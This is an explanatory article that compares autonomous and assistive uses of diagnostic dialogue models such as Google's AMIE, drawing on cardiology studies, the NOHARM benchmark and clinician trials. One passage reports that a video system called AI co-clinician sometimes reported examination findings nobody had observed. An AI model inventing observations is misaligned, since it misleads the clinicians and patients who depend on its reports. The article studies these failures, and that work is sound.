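# Should a diagnostic dialogue AI work alone or assist generalist clinicians?

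## What a diagnostic dialogue model does and what roles it can be given

A diagnostic dialogue model is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that interviews a patient as a doctor would, then suggests what might be wrong and what to do next. A much-studied example is AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, a research system that Google has rebuilt several times since 2024. A health service could use such a model autonomously, to give patients diagnoses or plans that no clinician has reviewed, or assistively, to inform a clinician who makes the decision.

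The question in this form comes from *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), a study of heart disease. The researchers gave AMIE and three general cardiologists the test results of 204 patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart conditions, and subspecialists judged the answers blind. The judges liked AMIE's answers at least as much as the cardiologists', but found more clinically significant errors in them. The researchers concluded that their results "do not support the deployment of LLMs like AMIE autonomously", and that helping generalists might suit it better. A generalist is a clinician without subspecialty training in the problem at hand, such as a family doctor or a general cardiologist faced with a rare genetic condition.

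That verdict has limits. The comparison included no dialogue with patients. AMIE read written test reports and filled in a form, without a history or physical examination. It also ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Whether the verdict still holds depends partly on what a full consultation requires of a model.

### One consultation, step by step

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how its version of AMIE gets from a patient's opening complaint to a plan. A hypothetical 58-year-old woman, for example, might type that she has had some tightness in her chest for two weeks.

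The model starts a structured profile that records the patient's age, sex, symptoms present and absent, past illnesses, family history and medicines, along with a ranked list of what it still needs to find out. It fills the gaps by taking a history, asking when the tightness began, how long it lasts and whether anyone in the family has had heart disease. After the first few exchanges it also drafts a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem, which the patient does not see. Her list might include angina (pain from heart muscle that is short of blood), acid reflux, a strained chest wall and a clot in the lung.

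The model then asks questions to separate the candidate diagnoses. Tightness that comes on with stairs and fades with rest suggests angina, burning after meals suggests reflux, and soreness when she presses on her ribs suggests the chest wall. Each answer changes the profile and the list, and a separate call to the model determines whether it has enough information to stop. This version can also request a photograph of a rash or, for cardiac symptoms, an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) if the patient has one.

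Once a further round of questions still supports its list of possible diagnoses, the model presents five to ten conditions in order, with the evidence for each. It then proposes a management plan covering tests, treatment, referral and follow-up, and answers the patient's questions about it. Afterwards it writes a summary that a clinician can review.

Stopping the questions too early can miss an urgent symptom. Angina would be far more urgent if this woman's tightness ever came on at rest, but she may not think to mention that unless someone asks.

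A typed conversation also misses whatever the patient does not type. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with a flare of chronic lung disease who never tells the chatbot about being critically short of breath, which a doctor on a video call would easily see. A text model cannot listen to a heart or press on an abdomen either.

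It is not obvious how much diagnostic accuracy a model loses by working only from text. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that in some settings the history alone yields 60–80% of diagnoses. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared text and video versions of AMIE on the same 100 acted cases and found similar diagnostic accuracy. The video version earned more points on checklists written for each case (83% against 75%), mostly for observing and examining the patient. The cases were not designed to require video, so the result is weak evidence about patients whose diagnosis depends on seeing them. But it suggests that the average loss in diagnostic accuracy is small, and that the danger is concentrated in a minority of patients whose appearance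 contradicts what they write or adds missing information.

Video closes only part of the gap, since nobody can feel a spleen or inspect the back of an eye through a webcam. It also introduced a new kind of failure. Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician, a separate Google system, sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had elicited or observed, apparently because they fitted the case so far.

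### How AMIE works

Tu and colleagues built the first AMIE by fine-tuning PaLM 2, or training it further, on examples that included medical exam questions, clinicians' summaries of hospital notes, and conversations from a set of nearly 99,000 transcripts of real visits in the United States. Because real transcripts cover a limited range of conditions and are full of interruptions, slang and half-finished sentences, the team generated more consultations through self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself.

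For a given disease, AMIE wrote a patient's story using web searches. One copy then played the patient and another the doctor, while a third checked whether the conversation had reached a natural end. A fourth copy, which was given the true diagnosis, critiqued the doctor's performance, and the doctor then started again with the same patient. This cycle of critique and retry happened twice per case. The team discarded conversations that failed to reach an accurate diagnosis, trained the next version of AMIE on the refined ones, and repeated the process. Each iteration produced 11,686 conversations covering 5,230 conditions.

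Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because the simulated doctor improves only as far as the critic can recognise good practice, and because the simulated patients did not span the backgrounds and personalities of real ones. In fully simulated tests, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient had low English literacy.

During a live conversation, this AMIE went through three stages before every reply. It first summarised the facts so far, updated the differential, listed missing information and estimated confidence and urgency. It then drafted a reply and the next question, or told the patient to go to an emergency department. Finally, it revised the draft to correct factual errors, remove repetition and improve empathy and layout. For the woman above, it might note in the first stage that it doesn't yet know whether she has pain at rest, then draft a question about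 it in the second.

Later versions put the clinical method in the prompts and software around a general model instead of in medical fine-tuning. Saab and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a publicly available model, inside a program that enforces the phases of history, diagnosis and follow-up. They thought a sophisticated prompt alone might get quite far, but that explicit phases would give more control and more reliable tracking of what remained uncertain. Nagda and colleagues use prompts to steer Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent talks to the patient, a second plans and reasons in the background, and a third watches and listens for clinical signs. Google also describes a version for managing disease over time, which pairs a conversational agent with a slower one that checks its reasoning against hundreds of pages of clinical guidance.

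"AMIE" is therefore the name of a family of systems. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) also lists extensions into oncology, cardiology and ophthalmology, and a result for one system may not hold for another. With the move to general models, prompts and a well-designed program may be able to replace specialised training. If so, a research system like AMIE is probably closer to an ordinary chatbot than the first version's elaborate self-play would suggest.

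### The comparison with primary care physicians

Tu and colleagues tested the PaLM 2 version of AMIE in simulated consultations with trained actors playing patients, a format medical schools use to examine students, called an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). The study, published in *Nature* in 2025, used 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the United Kingdom. For each scenario, an actor held two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each wrote a differential diagnosis and a plan. Three specialists in the relevant field graded both, also blind.

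AMIE's lists contained the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians' lists, whether the graders counted only the first entry or the first ten. The ten-entry comparison gives AMIE a slight advantage that the first-entry comparison doesn't, because AMIE always listed ten conditions and the physicians listed about five on average. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, with no statistically significant difference on the rest. The two measures on which specialists saw no clear difference were whether the advice to escalate to an in-person or video consultation was appropriate and whether the answers were free of invented statements. Both matter a good deal if nobody is supervising AMIE.

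The researchers also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. As rated by an automated grader, these diagnoses were about as accurate as those AMIE made from its own interviews, and more accurate than the physicians'. So the physicians had collected roughly the same information, and AMIE's advantage came from interpreting it better. This may be the paper's most useful result for choosing between autonomy and assistance, since it implies that a doctor could do the interviewing and still get much of the benefit by having the model read the transcript.

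The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they had to consult by text chat. Doctors are used to consulting by telephone or video, and they mostly use text for things like repeat prescriptions. They had two practice sessions with the chat tool. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which may have looked like greater care. In *AMIE*, Google's announcement of the work, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) conceded that the set-up "likely underestimates the real-world value of human conversations". These are reasons to discount the ratings for empathy and rapport most heavily. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

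But the handicap does not seem to explain AMIE's diagnostic lead. When Nagda and colleagues let ten physicians consult by video, with their own cameras off, the 2026 version of AMIE still listed the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. AMIE listed it among the top three in 98% of cases and the physicians in 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

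Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that physicians did better than AI co-clinician on video. The physicians scored 73% on physical examination, and the system scored 51%. On detecting red flags, the warning signs of something dangerous, the physicians scored 87% and the system 67%. The two studies used different systems, cases and physicians, so we can't tell which of these explains the disagreement. The three physicians in Shah's study were hospital academics who knew they were being compared with an AI, and they may have been unusually thorough. Nagda's physicians often asked questions instead of having patients perform examination manoeuvres.

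### Two kinds of error

Only ten of the 159 scenarios in the *Nature* study were designed around patients with no new worrying illness, though most primary care patients fit that description. Tu and colleagues call this an important limitation because most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out.

An omission error is a failure to provide something the patient needed, such as a diagnosis, a test or a referral. An unnecessary-care error is a recommendation for a test or treatment the patient does not need. If the woman with chest tightness has angina, sending her home with antacids and no ECG is an omission error. An invasive heart procedure would be unnecessary care if she has reflux, and would expose her to the procedure's risks.

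Two statistics describe how a test balances these errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Suppose 1,000 people report chest discomfort and 50 have dangerous heart disease, and suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% (all of these numbers are made up):

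- Of the 50 who are ill, it flags 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 who are not, it clears 760 and wrongly flags 190.

So 235 people get a warning, and about four in five of them do not have the disease. If 950 of the 1,000 people were ill instead, the same model would raise only 10 false alarms and appear to perform very well. A set of scenarios in which nearly everyone is sick can show that a model finds disease, but it gives very little information about how often the model would wrongly warn healthy people.

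O'Sullivan and colleagues likened AMIE and a cardiologist working together to a sensitive first test followed by a specific second test that confirms or dismisses the first one's findings. They drew this analogy because, in their study, AMIE's errors were mainly unnecessary care and the cardiologists' were mainly omissions.

### Four roles

The autonomous and assistive uses they contrast are two ends of a range, and researchers have since tried arrangements in between. A model could take any of four roles in the care of the woman with chest tightness, and her doctor has less authority to decide in each successive role.

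When the model gives a **second opinion**, the doctor questions and examines the patient and forms a view before consulting it. The doctor decides what to tell the model, what to take from its answer and what to tell the patient. In O'Sullivan's study, cardiologists wrote their own assessments, then saw AMIE's two months later and could revise theirs. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan describe an earlier experiment in which generalists used AMIE on difficult published cases. The main hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

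**Interview before a visit.** She chats with the model at home, and her doctor reads the result before seeing her. The doctor still examines her, can repeat any question, and decides on the diagnosis and the plan. But the model has chosen the first questions, which gives it some influence over what the doctor thinks of first. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried this with real patients in primary care, using an AMIE based on Gemini 2.5 models. The study was done in partnership with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*) and has since appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

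**Interview with later physician approval.** The model takes her history but withholds any advice specific to her. A physician later reads the record and approves, edits or rejects the proposed diagnosis and plan. This arrangement, called asynchronous oversight, is the subject of *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). The physician decides what she is told but may never speak to her, and then knows only what the model's questions brought out. If she mentions that the tightness has come on at rest and is getting worse, she cannot wait for a physician's review, so the model needs limited autonomy in emergencies, with standing permission to send her to hospital at once.

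**Unsupervised care.** The model tells the patient what she probably has and what to do about it, and no clinician reviews the exchange. It decides whether she needs an ECG, whether her symptoms are reflux, and whether she can wait until next week. She decides only whether to believe it. When Shah and colleagues tested AI co-clinician on unstable angina, the dangerous form that can precede a heart attack, it routinely cut the conversation short and insisted on the emergency room, but would not name the tests that should follow. That is tolerable if she reaches a hospital, where clinicians can order the tests. Wrongly diagnosing reflux is harder to recover from, because no one is in a position to notice the mistake until she gets worse or seeks another opinion.

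## How the model's errors differ from a generalist's

The danger of using a model without supervision depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the number. In the 2024 heart study by O'Sullivan and colleagues, subspecialists read the model's and the generalists' answers about the same patients and wrote down what was wrong with each, which allows a fairly detailed comparison.

### How the heart study worked

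The 204 patients were consecutive cases at the Stanford Center for Inherited Cardiovascular Disease, with a median age of 59. Most had a cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The most common type, which affected 41 patients, was hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an often inherited thickening of the muscle. The researchers classed only 42 patients, about a fifth, as general or non-genetic cases.

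The three general cardiologists came from outside Stanford, and none had dedicated training in cardiovascular genetics. The cardiologists and AMIE worked from written reports of ECGs, ultrasound scans, MRI and other tests. On a form, they assessed whether the patient had a genetic heart disease and needed a specialist centre, gave a diagnosis and management plan, and listed further questions and tests that would help. They then received any genetic test results and could change their answers.

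The researchers prepared AMIE with nine other patients. They used five to choose a prompting method and put the other four into the prompt as worked examples, with a specialist's model answers to the same form. For each patient, AMIE drafted an answer, searched the web for guidelines, then criticised and revised the draft.

The judges were four subspecialists from the Stanford centre. In each of ten domains they could prefer AMIE, prefer the cardiologist or call a tie.

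| Domain | Preferred AMIE | Preferred cardiologist | Tie | Significant lead for AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire response | 45.1% | 39.7% | 15.2% | No |
| Overall impression | 39.7% | 32.4% | 27.9% | No |
| Is there a genetic heart condition? | 27.5% | 28.4% | 44.1% | No |
| Explanation of that answer | 41.2% | 30.9% | 27.9% | Yes |
| Need for referral | 27.5% | 29.4% | 43.1% | No |
| Most likely diagnosis | 32.3% | 33.3% | 34.3% | No |
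| Further questions for the patient | 49.5% | 29.9% | 20.6% | Yes |
| Further tests | 48.0% | 35.2% | 16.7% | Yes |
| Management | 47.5% | 34.7% | 17.7% | Yes |
| Effect of the genetic results | 38.2% | 28.9% | 30.4% | Yes |

AMIE's five leads are all in domains where a longer answer has more chances to impress. The two sides were almost level on the yes-or-no judgement about genetic disease, the referral decision and the diagnosis. The researchers also used a lenient significance test with 90% intervals, and the interval for the genetic results starts at exactly zero. With the usual 95% intervals, AMIE would probably keep three of its five leads.

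The subspecialists also judged each answer separately, with five yes-or-no questions. They found a clinically significant error in 20.6% of AMIE's answers and 10.8% of the cardiologists', and content that should not have been there in 29.4% and 15.2%. AMIE left out important content slightly less often (16.7% against 21.6%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Correct reasoning was about equally common, at 72% for AMIE and 74% for the cardiologists. AMIE's answers less often contained anything inaccurate or inapplicable for some demographic group (29.4% against 35.8%).

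The judges liked AMIE's answers as much as the cardiologists', but found serious errors in twice as many of AMIE's. Length probably explains much of this, because each additional recommendation can add something useful or introduce an error. A cardiologist reading the answer can keep the useful parts, while a patient using the model alone gets the errors too, so for autonomous use the error rate matters more than the judges' preference.

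### Omissions and unnecessary care

The researchers analysed the subspecialists' written comments on the errors. Omissions made up 92% of the cardiologists' clinically significant errors and 35.5% of AMIE's. Errors involving unnecessary care made up 8% of the cardiologists' and 64.9% of AMIE's.

Most of AMIE's unnecessary suggestions were for additional or repeat non-invasive tests, such as ultrasound scans, MRI and Holter monitors (wearable ECG recorders). But 9.1% of its errors were suggestions for unnecessary invasive procedures. One example is transoesophageal echocardiography, in which a doctor passes an ultrasound probe down the patient's throat. Another is an electrophysiology study, in which a doctor threads wires through a vein into the heart to test its electrical system.

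These percentages are easy to misread. They are shares of each side's errors, and AMIE made errors in about twice as many answers. Applying them to the error rates gives a rough count for the 204 patients, assuming one error per faulty answer and that the errors in the comments were typical:

- Serious omissions: about 15 for AMIE and 20 for the cardiologists.
- Unnecessary care: about 27 for AMIE, including 4 invasive procedures, and 2 for the cardiologists.

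AMIE made only slightly fewer serious omissions than the cardiologists, and it added many unnecessary recommendations.

The breakdown is based on few answers. The subspecialists commented on clinically significant errors in about 15 of the cardiologists' answers (7.4%) and about 37 of AMIE's (18.1%). Because the cardiologists' count is so small, the 92% figure could easily have been somewhat lower or higher. But the gap between 8% and 65% for unnecessary care is wide enough that its direction is probably right.

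Some of AMIE's errors were also more serious than "unnecessary care" suggests. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, another Google model, summarise the comments, and a subspecialist checked the summary. According to the summary, AMIE recommended a Holter recording for someone who had already had one, overlooked a pacemaker and discussed pregnancy in a 50-year-old. It also mistook carriers of a gene variant for people with the disease and confused different cardiomyopathies. In some cases it suggested mavacamten, a drug for obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, before anyone had established the diagnosis. Mistaking a carrier for a patient can affect a whole family, because an inherited diagnosis is a reason to test the patient's children and siblings.

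The cardiologists tended to settle on one diagnosis too early. They missed rarer conditions, left out MRI scans that would have helped, and sometimes neither referred the patient nor recommended family screening when they had results showing a disease-causing variant.

### A patient whose disease the cardiologist missed

The researchers describe a 69-year-old with only mildly abnormal test results. An ultrasound showed a vigorously contracting heart with slight thickening of the wall between its two main pumping chambers. Nothing obstructed the blood leaving the heart at rest, but when the patient tried to breathe out against a closed airway, a pressure difference of 24 mmHg appeared, a sign of modest obstruction. Over twelve days, a heart monitor recorded 36 short runs of rapid heartbeat.

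The general cardiologist noted the vigorous contraction and the obstruction on straining, but answered that the patient had no genetic heart condition and needed no referral. AMIE interpreted the same findings as probable obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and recommended referral to a specialist centre, genetic testing and a cardiac MRI. The subspecialists agreed with AMIE.

This was a serious omission by the cardiologist. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is among the leading causes of sudden cardiac death in young adults, and O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of Americans with the disease are undiagnosed. The patient's relatives might have it too.

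AMIE also proposed an exercise test and tests for amyloidosis and Fabry disease, two rarer conditions that can thicken the heart. Proposing such a broad set of tests helped find the disease in this case, but in a patient without the disease it would lead to the needless testing that the subspecialists criticised elsewhere.

AMIE was also inconsistent about this patient. Its written answer recommended assessing the risk of sudden death and the possible need for an implanted defibrillator. When the researchers had it produce a sample conversation with the cardiologist about the same case, it omitted both, as noted in the subspecialist commentary. The researchers chose the case as an illustration, so it can't show how often AMIE catches a missed diagnosis.

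### Would a cardiologist notice AMIE's errors?

O'Sullivan and colleagues consider AMIE's errors acceptable in an assistant partly because cardiologists can detect them and few involve invasive tests. Their evidence that cardiologists can detect the errors is indirect. When the general cardiologists revised their own answers after seeing AMIE's, subspecialists judged the revisions better far more often than worse. But nobody asked the general cardiologists to find AMIE's errors or counted how many they caught. Only the subspecialists demonstrably detected the errors, and they have the training that the general cardiologists lacked.

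Some errors, like the repeated Holter test or the overlooked pacemaker, would be obvious to any cardiologist with the records open. A misread gene variant is much harder to catch, since unfamiliar genetics is one of the main reasons a generalist would consult the model. Omissions, which made up roughly a third of AMIE's clinically significant errors, are harder still because the cardiologist has to think of what is missing. For example, the subspecialists found that AMIE sometimes failed to mention anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) for patients who needed them.

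A cardiologist may also think an additional MRI is optional but order it anyway, because skipping it feels riskier once someone has suggested it. The scan takes a slot from another patient and can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. On the rough count above, AMIE recommended an unnecessary invasive procedure for about one patient in 50. That rate is low for a research study, but it would involve many patients if a health service used the model widely.

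So the researchers' argument is fairly convincing for redundant tests, but weak for genetics and omissions. It does not support unsupervised use, where only the patient is available to catch an error.

### How far the heart study's results carry

The patients already had a referral for suspected inherited heart disease, and most had some form of heart muscle disease. A cautious cardiologist could therefore miss a lot of disease, and a suggested further test had a reasonable chance of finding something. In an ordinary cardiology clinic, AMIE's tendency to suggest disease would probably produce more false alarms, and O'Sullivan and colleagues expect more unnecessary referrals there.

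But the patients had also had an unusual number of tests before AMIE reviewed their records. About 59% had a cardiac MRI report and 72% had genetic results, so another test was often a repeat. For patients who had had fewer tests, some of AMIE's suggestions would have been necessary. The two effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the study which is larger.

AMIE worked from written reports, which helped it because other specialists had already interpreted the scans and tracings. Both sides also received any mistakes in those reports, with no chance to catch them. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the set-up resembled an electronic consultation, in which a specialist answers a colleague's written question. The result therefore applies better to electronic consultations than to clinic visits.

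Three cardiologists are very few to represent generalists as a group. The study's error margins come from repeatedly resampling the results, so they don't capture how much the answers might have differed with three other cardiologists. All four judges worked at the same centre, and specialists elsewhere might disagree about which tests are unnecessary.

### How NOHARM scores harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised mid-2026) reports a much larger set of measurements. NOHARM is a benchmark that tests the medical advice language models give. It is based on 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent electronically to specialists, ten in each of ten specialties. Physicians changed incidental details to protect the patients' identities.

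For each case, the researchers compiled a long list of things a doctor might do, good and bad. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, which a physician condensed to 4,249 with the help of two models. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9:

- A rating of 7 to 9 means that a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission.
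- A rating of 1 to 3 means that a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission (a harmful action).
- A rating of 4 to 6 means that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.

The further an action's rating is from 5, the more serious the error. Errors are severe for actions rated 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

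One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wanted to continue, and her doctor asked whether she could. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with preventive medicines and a slower drip. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

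The models answer in free text, and other language models match each recommendation to the rated list. These automated graders agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, so the test is cheap to repeat whenever a new model appears. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, where developers submit systems, estimates that a full run on a large model costs $125 to $400.

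The overall score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that stays low if either of them is low. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended, and omissions lower it. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, and harmful actions lower it. Both measures give a mild item a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24.

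Under these weights, omitting one crucial action can lower recall far more than adding several uncertain tests lowers precision. Suppose there are four appropriate actions, one severe if omitted, one moderate and two mild, for a total weight of 34. A model that recommends everything except the severe one has a recall of 10/34, or 29%. Another model recommends all four and adds four tests that the physicians rated uncertain. Its recall is 100%. Uncertain actions count one third each, so its precision is 34/(34 + 4/3), or 96%.

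### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools, which look up medical sources before answering. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. For comparison, a hypothetical doctor who did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. So the weakest system reduced the potential for severe harm by only about a third, and the best by more than nine tenths. AMBOSS, which makes the clinical search tool LiSA, reports in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that LiSA was the best system.

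More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and nearly every system had lower recall than precision. In the paper's first version, omissions made up 76.6% of all harmful errors. That older figure appears in Lazarus (2026), *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, a *Fortune* report on the July results.

The rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of actual injury. The cases were also questions that primary care doctors had found puzzling enough to ask a specialist about, so a model might do better on routine visits.

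The benchmark also includes 1,000 variants of the 100 cases. Each adds or changes a detail, such as an old illness, that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every system did worse on the variants. The researchers tracked each system's lowest score as they added variants, and that score would fall somewhat anyway because a model's answers vary between attempts. The result is still worrying for unsupervised use, because patients will mention irrelevant details.

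A second model can catch some of the first one's errors. Wu and colleagues had models review and revise each other's answers, and a reviewer from a different company improved the score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. This suggests that different companies' models miss partly different things. But a weak final reviewer could make a good answer worse, and which model reviewed last mattered more than whether the models came from different companies. In the heart study, AMIE critiqued its own answers, with no second model to review them.

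### Why the two studies disagree

O'Sullivan and colleagues found that AMIE mostly erred by recommending too much, while Wu and colleagues found that the models in NOHARM mostly erred by recommending too little. Differences between the models may explain some of this, since NOHARM tested later models than AMIE's, and their designs varied. But the studies also measured different things, and I doubt that the models explain most of the difference.

 

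NOHARM and the heart study differ most obviously in their scoring. NOHARM's raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or strain on the health system, so many wasteful tests fell in the uncertain range, where they barely affect the score. The heart study's judges could mark such tests as clinically significant errors.

NOHARM is also strict about omissions. Its automated graders often count an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might reasonably think the question didn't cover. Each case had about 42 rated actions, so there were many chances for an omission. The heart study's judges had no such checklist and were asked whether anything important was missing.

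The studies' questions also encouraged different kinds of answers. The heart study's form asked which further tests would help with both the diagnosis and the management plan, which encouraged additional suggestions. NOHARM asked for a plan in free text. General-purpose models scored higher when Wu and colleagues told them to be complete, which suggests that some of the omissions came from how the models interpreted the task.

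Finally, the heart patients had already had most of the relevant tests, so the typical mistake AMIE could make was to repeat one. NOHARM's patients were at an earlier stage, when a primary care doctor was asking what to do next, and the typical mistake was to miss a necessary step.

The two results are compatible because a model can recommend too many tests for a thoroughly investigated patient and still forget something essential for a patient whose investigation has just begun. The heart study therefore doesn't show that only doctors omit things, and a reviewer needs to look for actions the model missed as well as cross out unnecessary ones. Generalists do omit a great deal: on NOHARM's cases, the 101 physicians in an accompanying trial scored below the leading models. But the physicians also thought of appropriate actions that their AI assistant had left out.

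Eric Topol, a cardiologist who co-chairs the physician review programme of Doximity, one of the companies whose tools NOHARM tested, told Lazarus that "errors of omission need to be brought as close to zero as possible". But a model could achieve that by recommending nearly everything. Wu and colleagues checked whether long answers scored higher simply because they included more, and found that a penalty for length hardly changed the ranking. The leading systems are therefore unlikely to be just padding their answers, but this check doesn't show how many needless tests they recommend.

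### Which errors have shrunk in newer models

Omissions appear to have fallen the most, and better systems seem to have improved largely by leaving out less. In NOHARM's mid-2026 results, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in systems that were weaker overall, although they still dominated across the whole group. These results compare different systems rather than tracking one over time, so they are only indirect evidence of a trend.

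Overall scores have kept rising. AMBOSS's tool scored 86.2% in July 2026, and in November Medscape, a medical information company, announced 88.6% for its own model, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*. These are combined scores, so we can't tell from them whether the improvement came from fewer omissions or fewer harmful actions.

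Progress on omissions may also not carry over to live consultations. NOHARM's models received written cases in which a doctor had already identified the question, whereas in a live consultation the model has to detect the problem itself. In the 2026 video study described earlier, Google's AI co-clinician missed more red flags than the physicians did.

It is much less clear whether unnecessary care has declined since 2024. NOHARM's scoring penalizes wasteful tests too lightly to settle the question, and a system trained or prompted to omit less could easily recommend more of them. O'Sullivan and colleagues have published their 204 cases, so researchers could give a current model the same form and have subspecialists count the needless scans and procedures. A fairer test of unsupervised use would add patients from an ordinary clinic, most of whom don't have inherited heart disease.

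## What trials of assisted clinicians have found

In the 2024 heart study, the generalists mostly left things out and AMIE mostly added too much, so a generalist who reads the model's answer might give better advice than either alone. But the generalist might also copy the model's mistakes or ignore its good suggestions. Researchers have tested this by having clinicians work through cases with and without a model, and the gains range from large to almost nothing.

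### Cardiologists revising their own answers

In the second phase of the 2024 study, O'Sullivan and colleagues let the three general cardiologists revise their answers after reading AMIE's. The cardiologists changed 195 of their 204 answers. Subspecialists who did not know which answers had been revised preferred the revised answer in 63.7% of cases and the original in 3.4%, and rated the rest as ties.

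The improvement was mostly in the management plans, where the subspecialists preferred the revision for 55.8% of patients and the original for 1.5%. AMIE mostly helped the cardiologists complete plans they had already begun. They added items such as family screening, risk factors for sudden death and newer drugs for rare diseases, often in very short edits. The revised diagnosis was better for 22.0% of patients and worse for 2.4%. The revised decision on whether to refer the patient to a specialist centre was better for about six of the 204 patients and worse for none.

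We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from AMIE. The cardiologists also got a second look at each patient two months after their first attempt, and might have noticed omissions on their own, such as failing to mention the patient's children. No cardiologist revised without AMIE, so we can't measure the effect of the second look alone. The format also favours the later version, because a cardiologist who keeps the original text and adds one useful sentence has almost certainly improved it. O'Sullivan and colleagues reported no error rate for the revised answers, so we don't know how many of AMIE's unnecessary tests the cardiologists copied.

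A later trial in kidney medicine suggests that before-and-after comparisons can overstate the benefit of AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without AI. Doctors in the AI group answered each case, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then change their answer. The share of their answers with the correct diagnosis among the top three rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, a gain of 32 percentage points. But the doctors without AI scored 37.2%, only 20 points below the AI group's final score. The AI group may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming, or they may have been weaker by chance.

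### The randomised cardiology trial

The Stanford and Google researchers then ran a randomised comparison, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each of 107 consecutive patients from the same Stanford centre, and one of the two, chosen at random, had AMIE's help. AMIE now ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no extra medical training. The assisted cardiologist could read its completed assessment and ask it questions in a chat window.

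Both cardiologists had the raw ECGs, scans and other test data as well as the written reports, while AMIE had only the reports. Neither AMIE nor the cardiologists received genetic test results. One of three subspecialists compared each pair of assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

| Subspecialists' judgement | Cardiologist with AMIE | Cardiologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the whole assessment | 46.7% | 32.7% |
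| Preferred the management plan | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| Preferred the choice of further tests | 43.9% | 30.8% |
| Found a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Found important content missing | 17.8% | 37.4% |

There was no clear difference in the diagnosis or the referral decision. The paper's conclusion also includes less erroneous extra content among AMIE's benefits, but that difference was not statistically significant.

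The preference result for the whole assessment is weaker than its reported P value of 0.02 suggests. The researchers used a test that treats the two percentages as if they came from separate groups of patients. But each patient produced a single verdict, so the natural comparison is 50 wins against 35, with 22 ties. If AMIE made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. The results for errors and missing content are firmer because they come from a test meant for paired cases, and they matter more to a patient than which answer the judges preferred.

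The subspecialists' comments give some idea of what AMIE changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted these comments for the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. The subspecialists mentioned missing genetic tests or family screening ten times for unassisted cardiologists and five times for assisted ones. The difference was smaller for missed or incorrect diagnoses, which they mentioned seven times without AMIE and five times with it. One assisted cardiologist missed that the patient had taken adriamycin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart.

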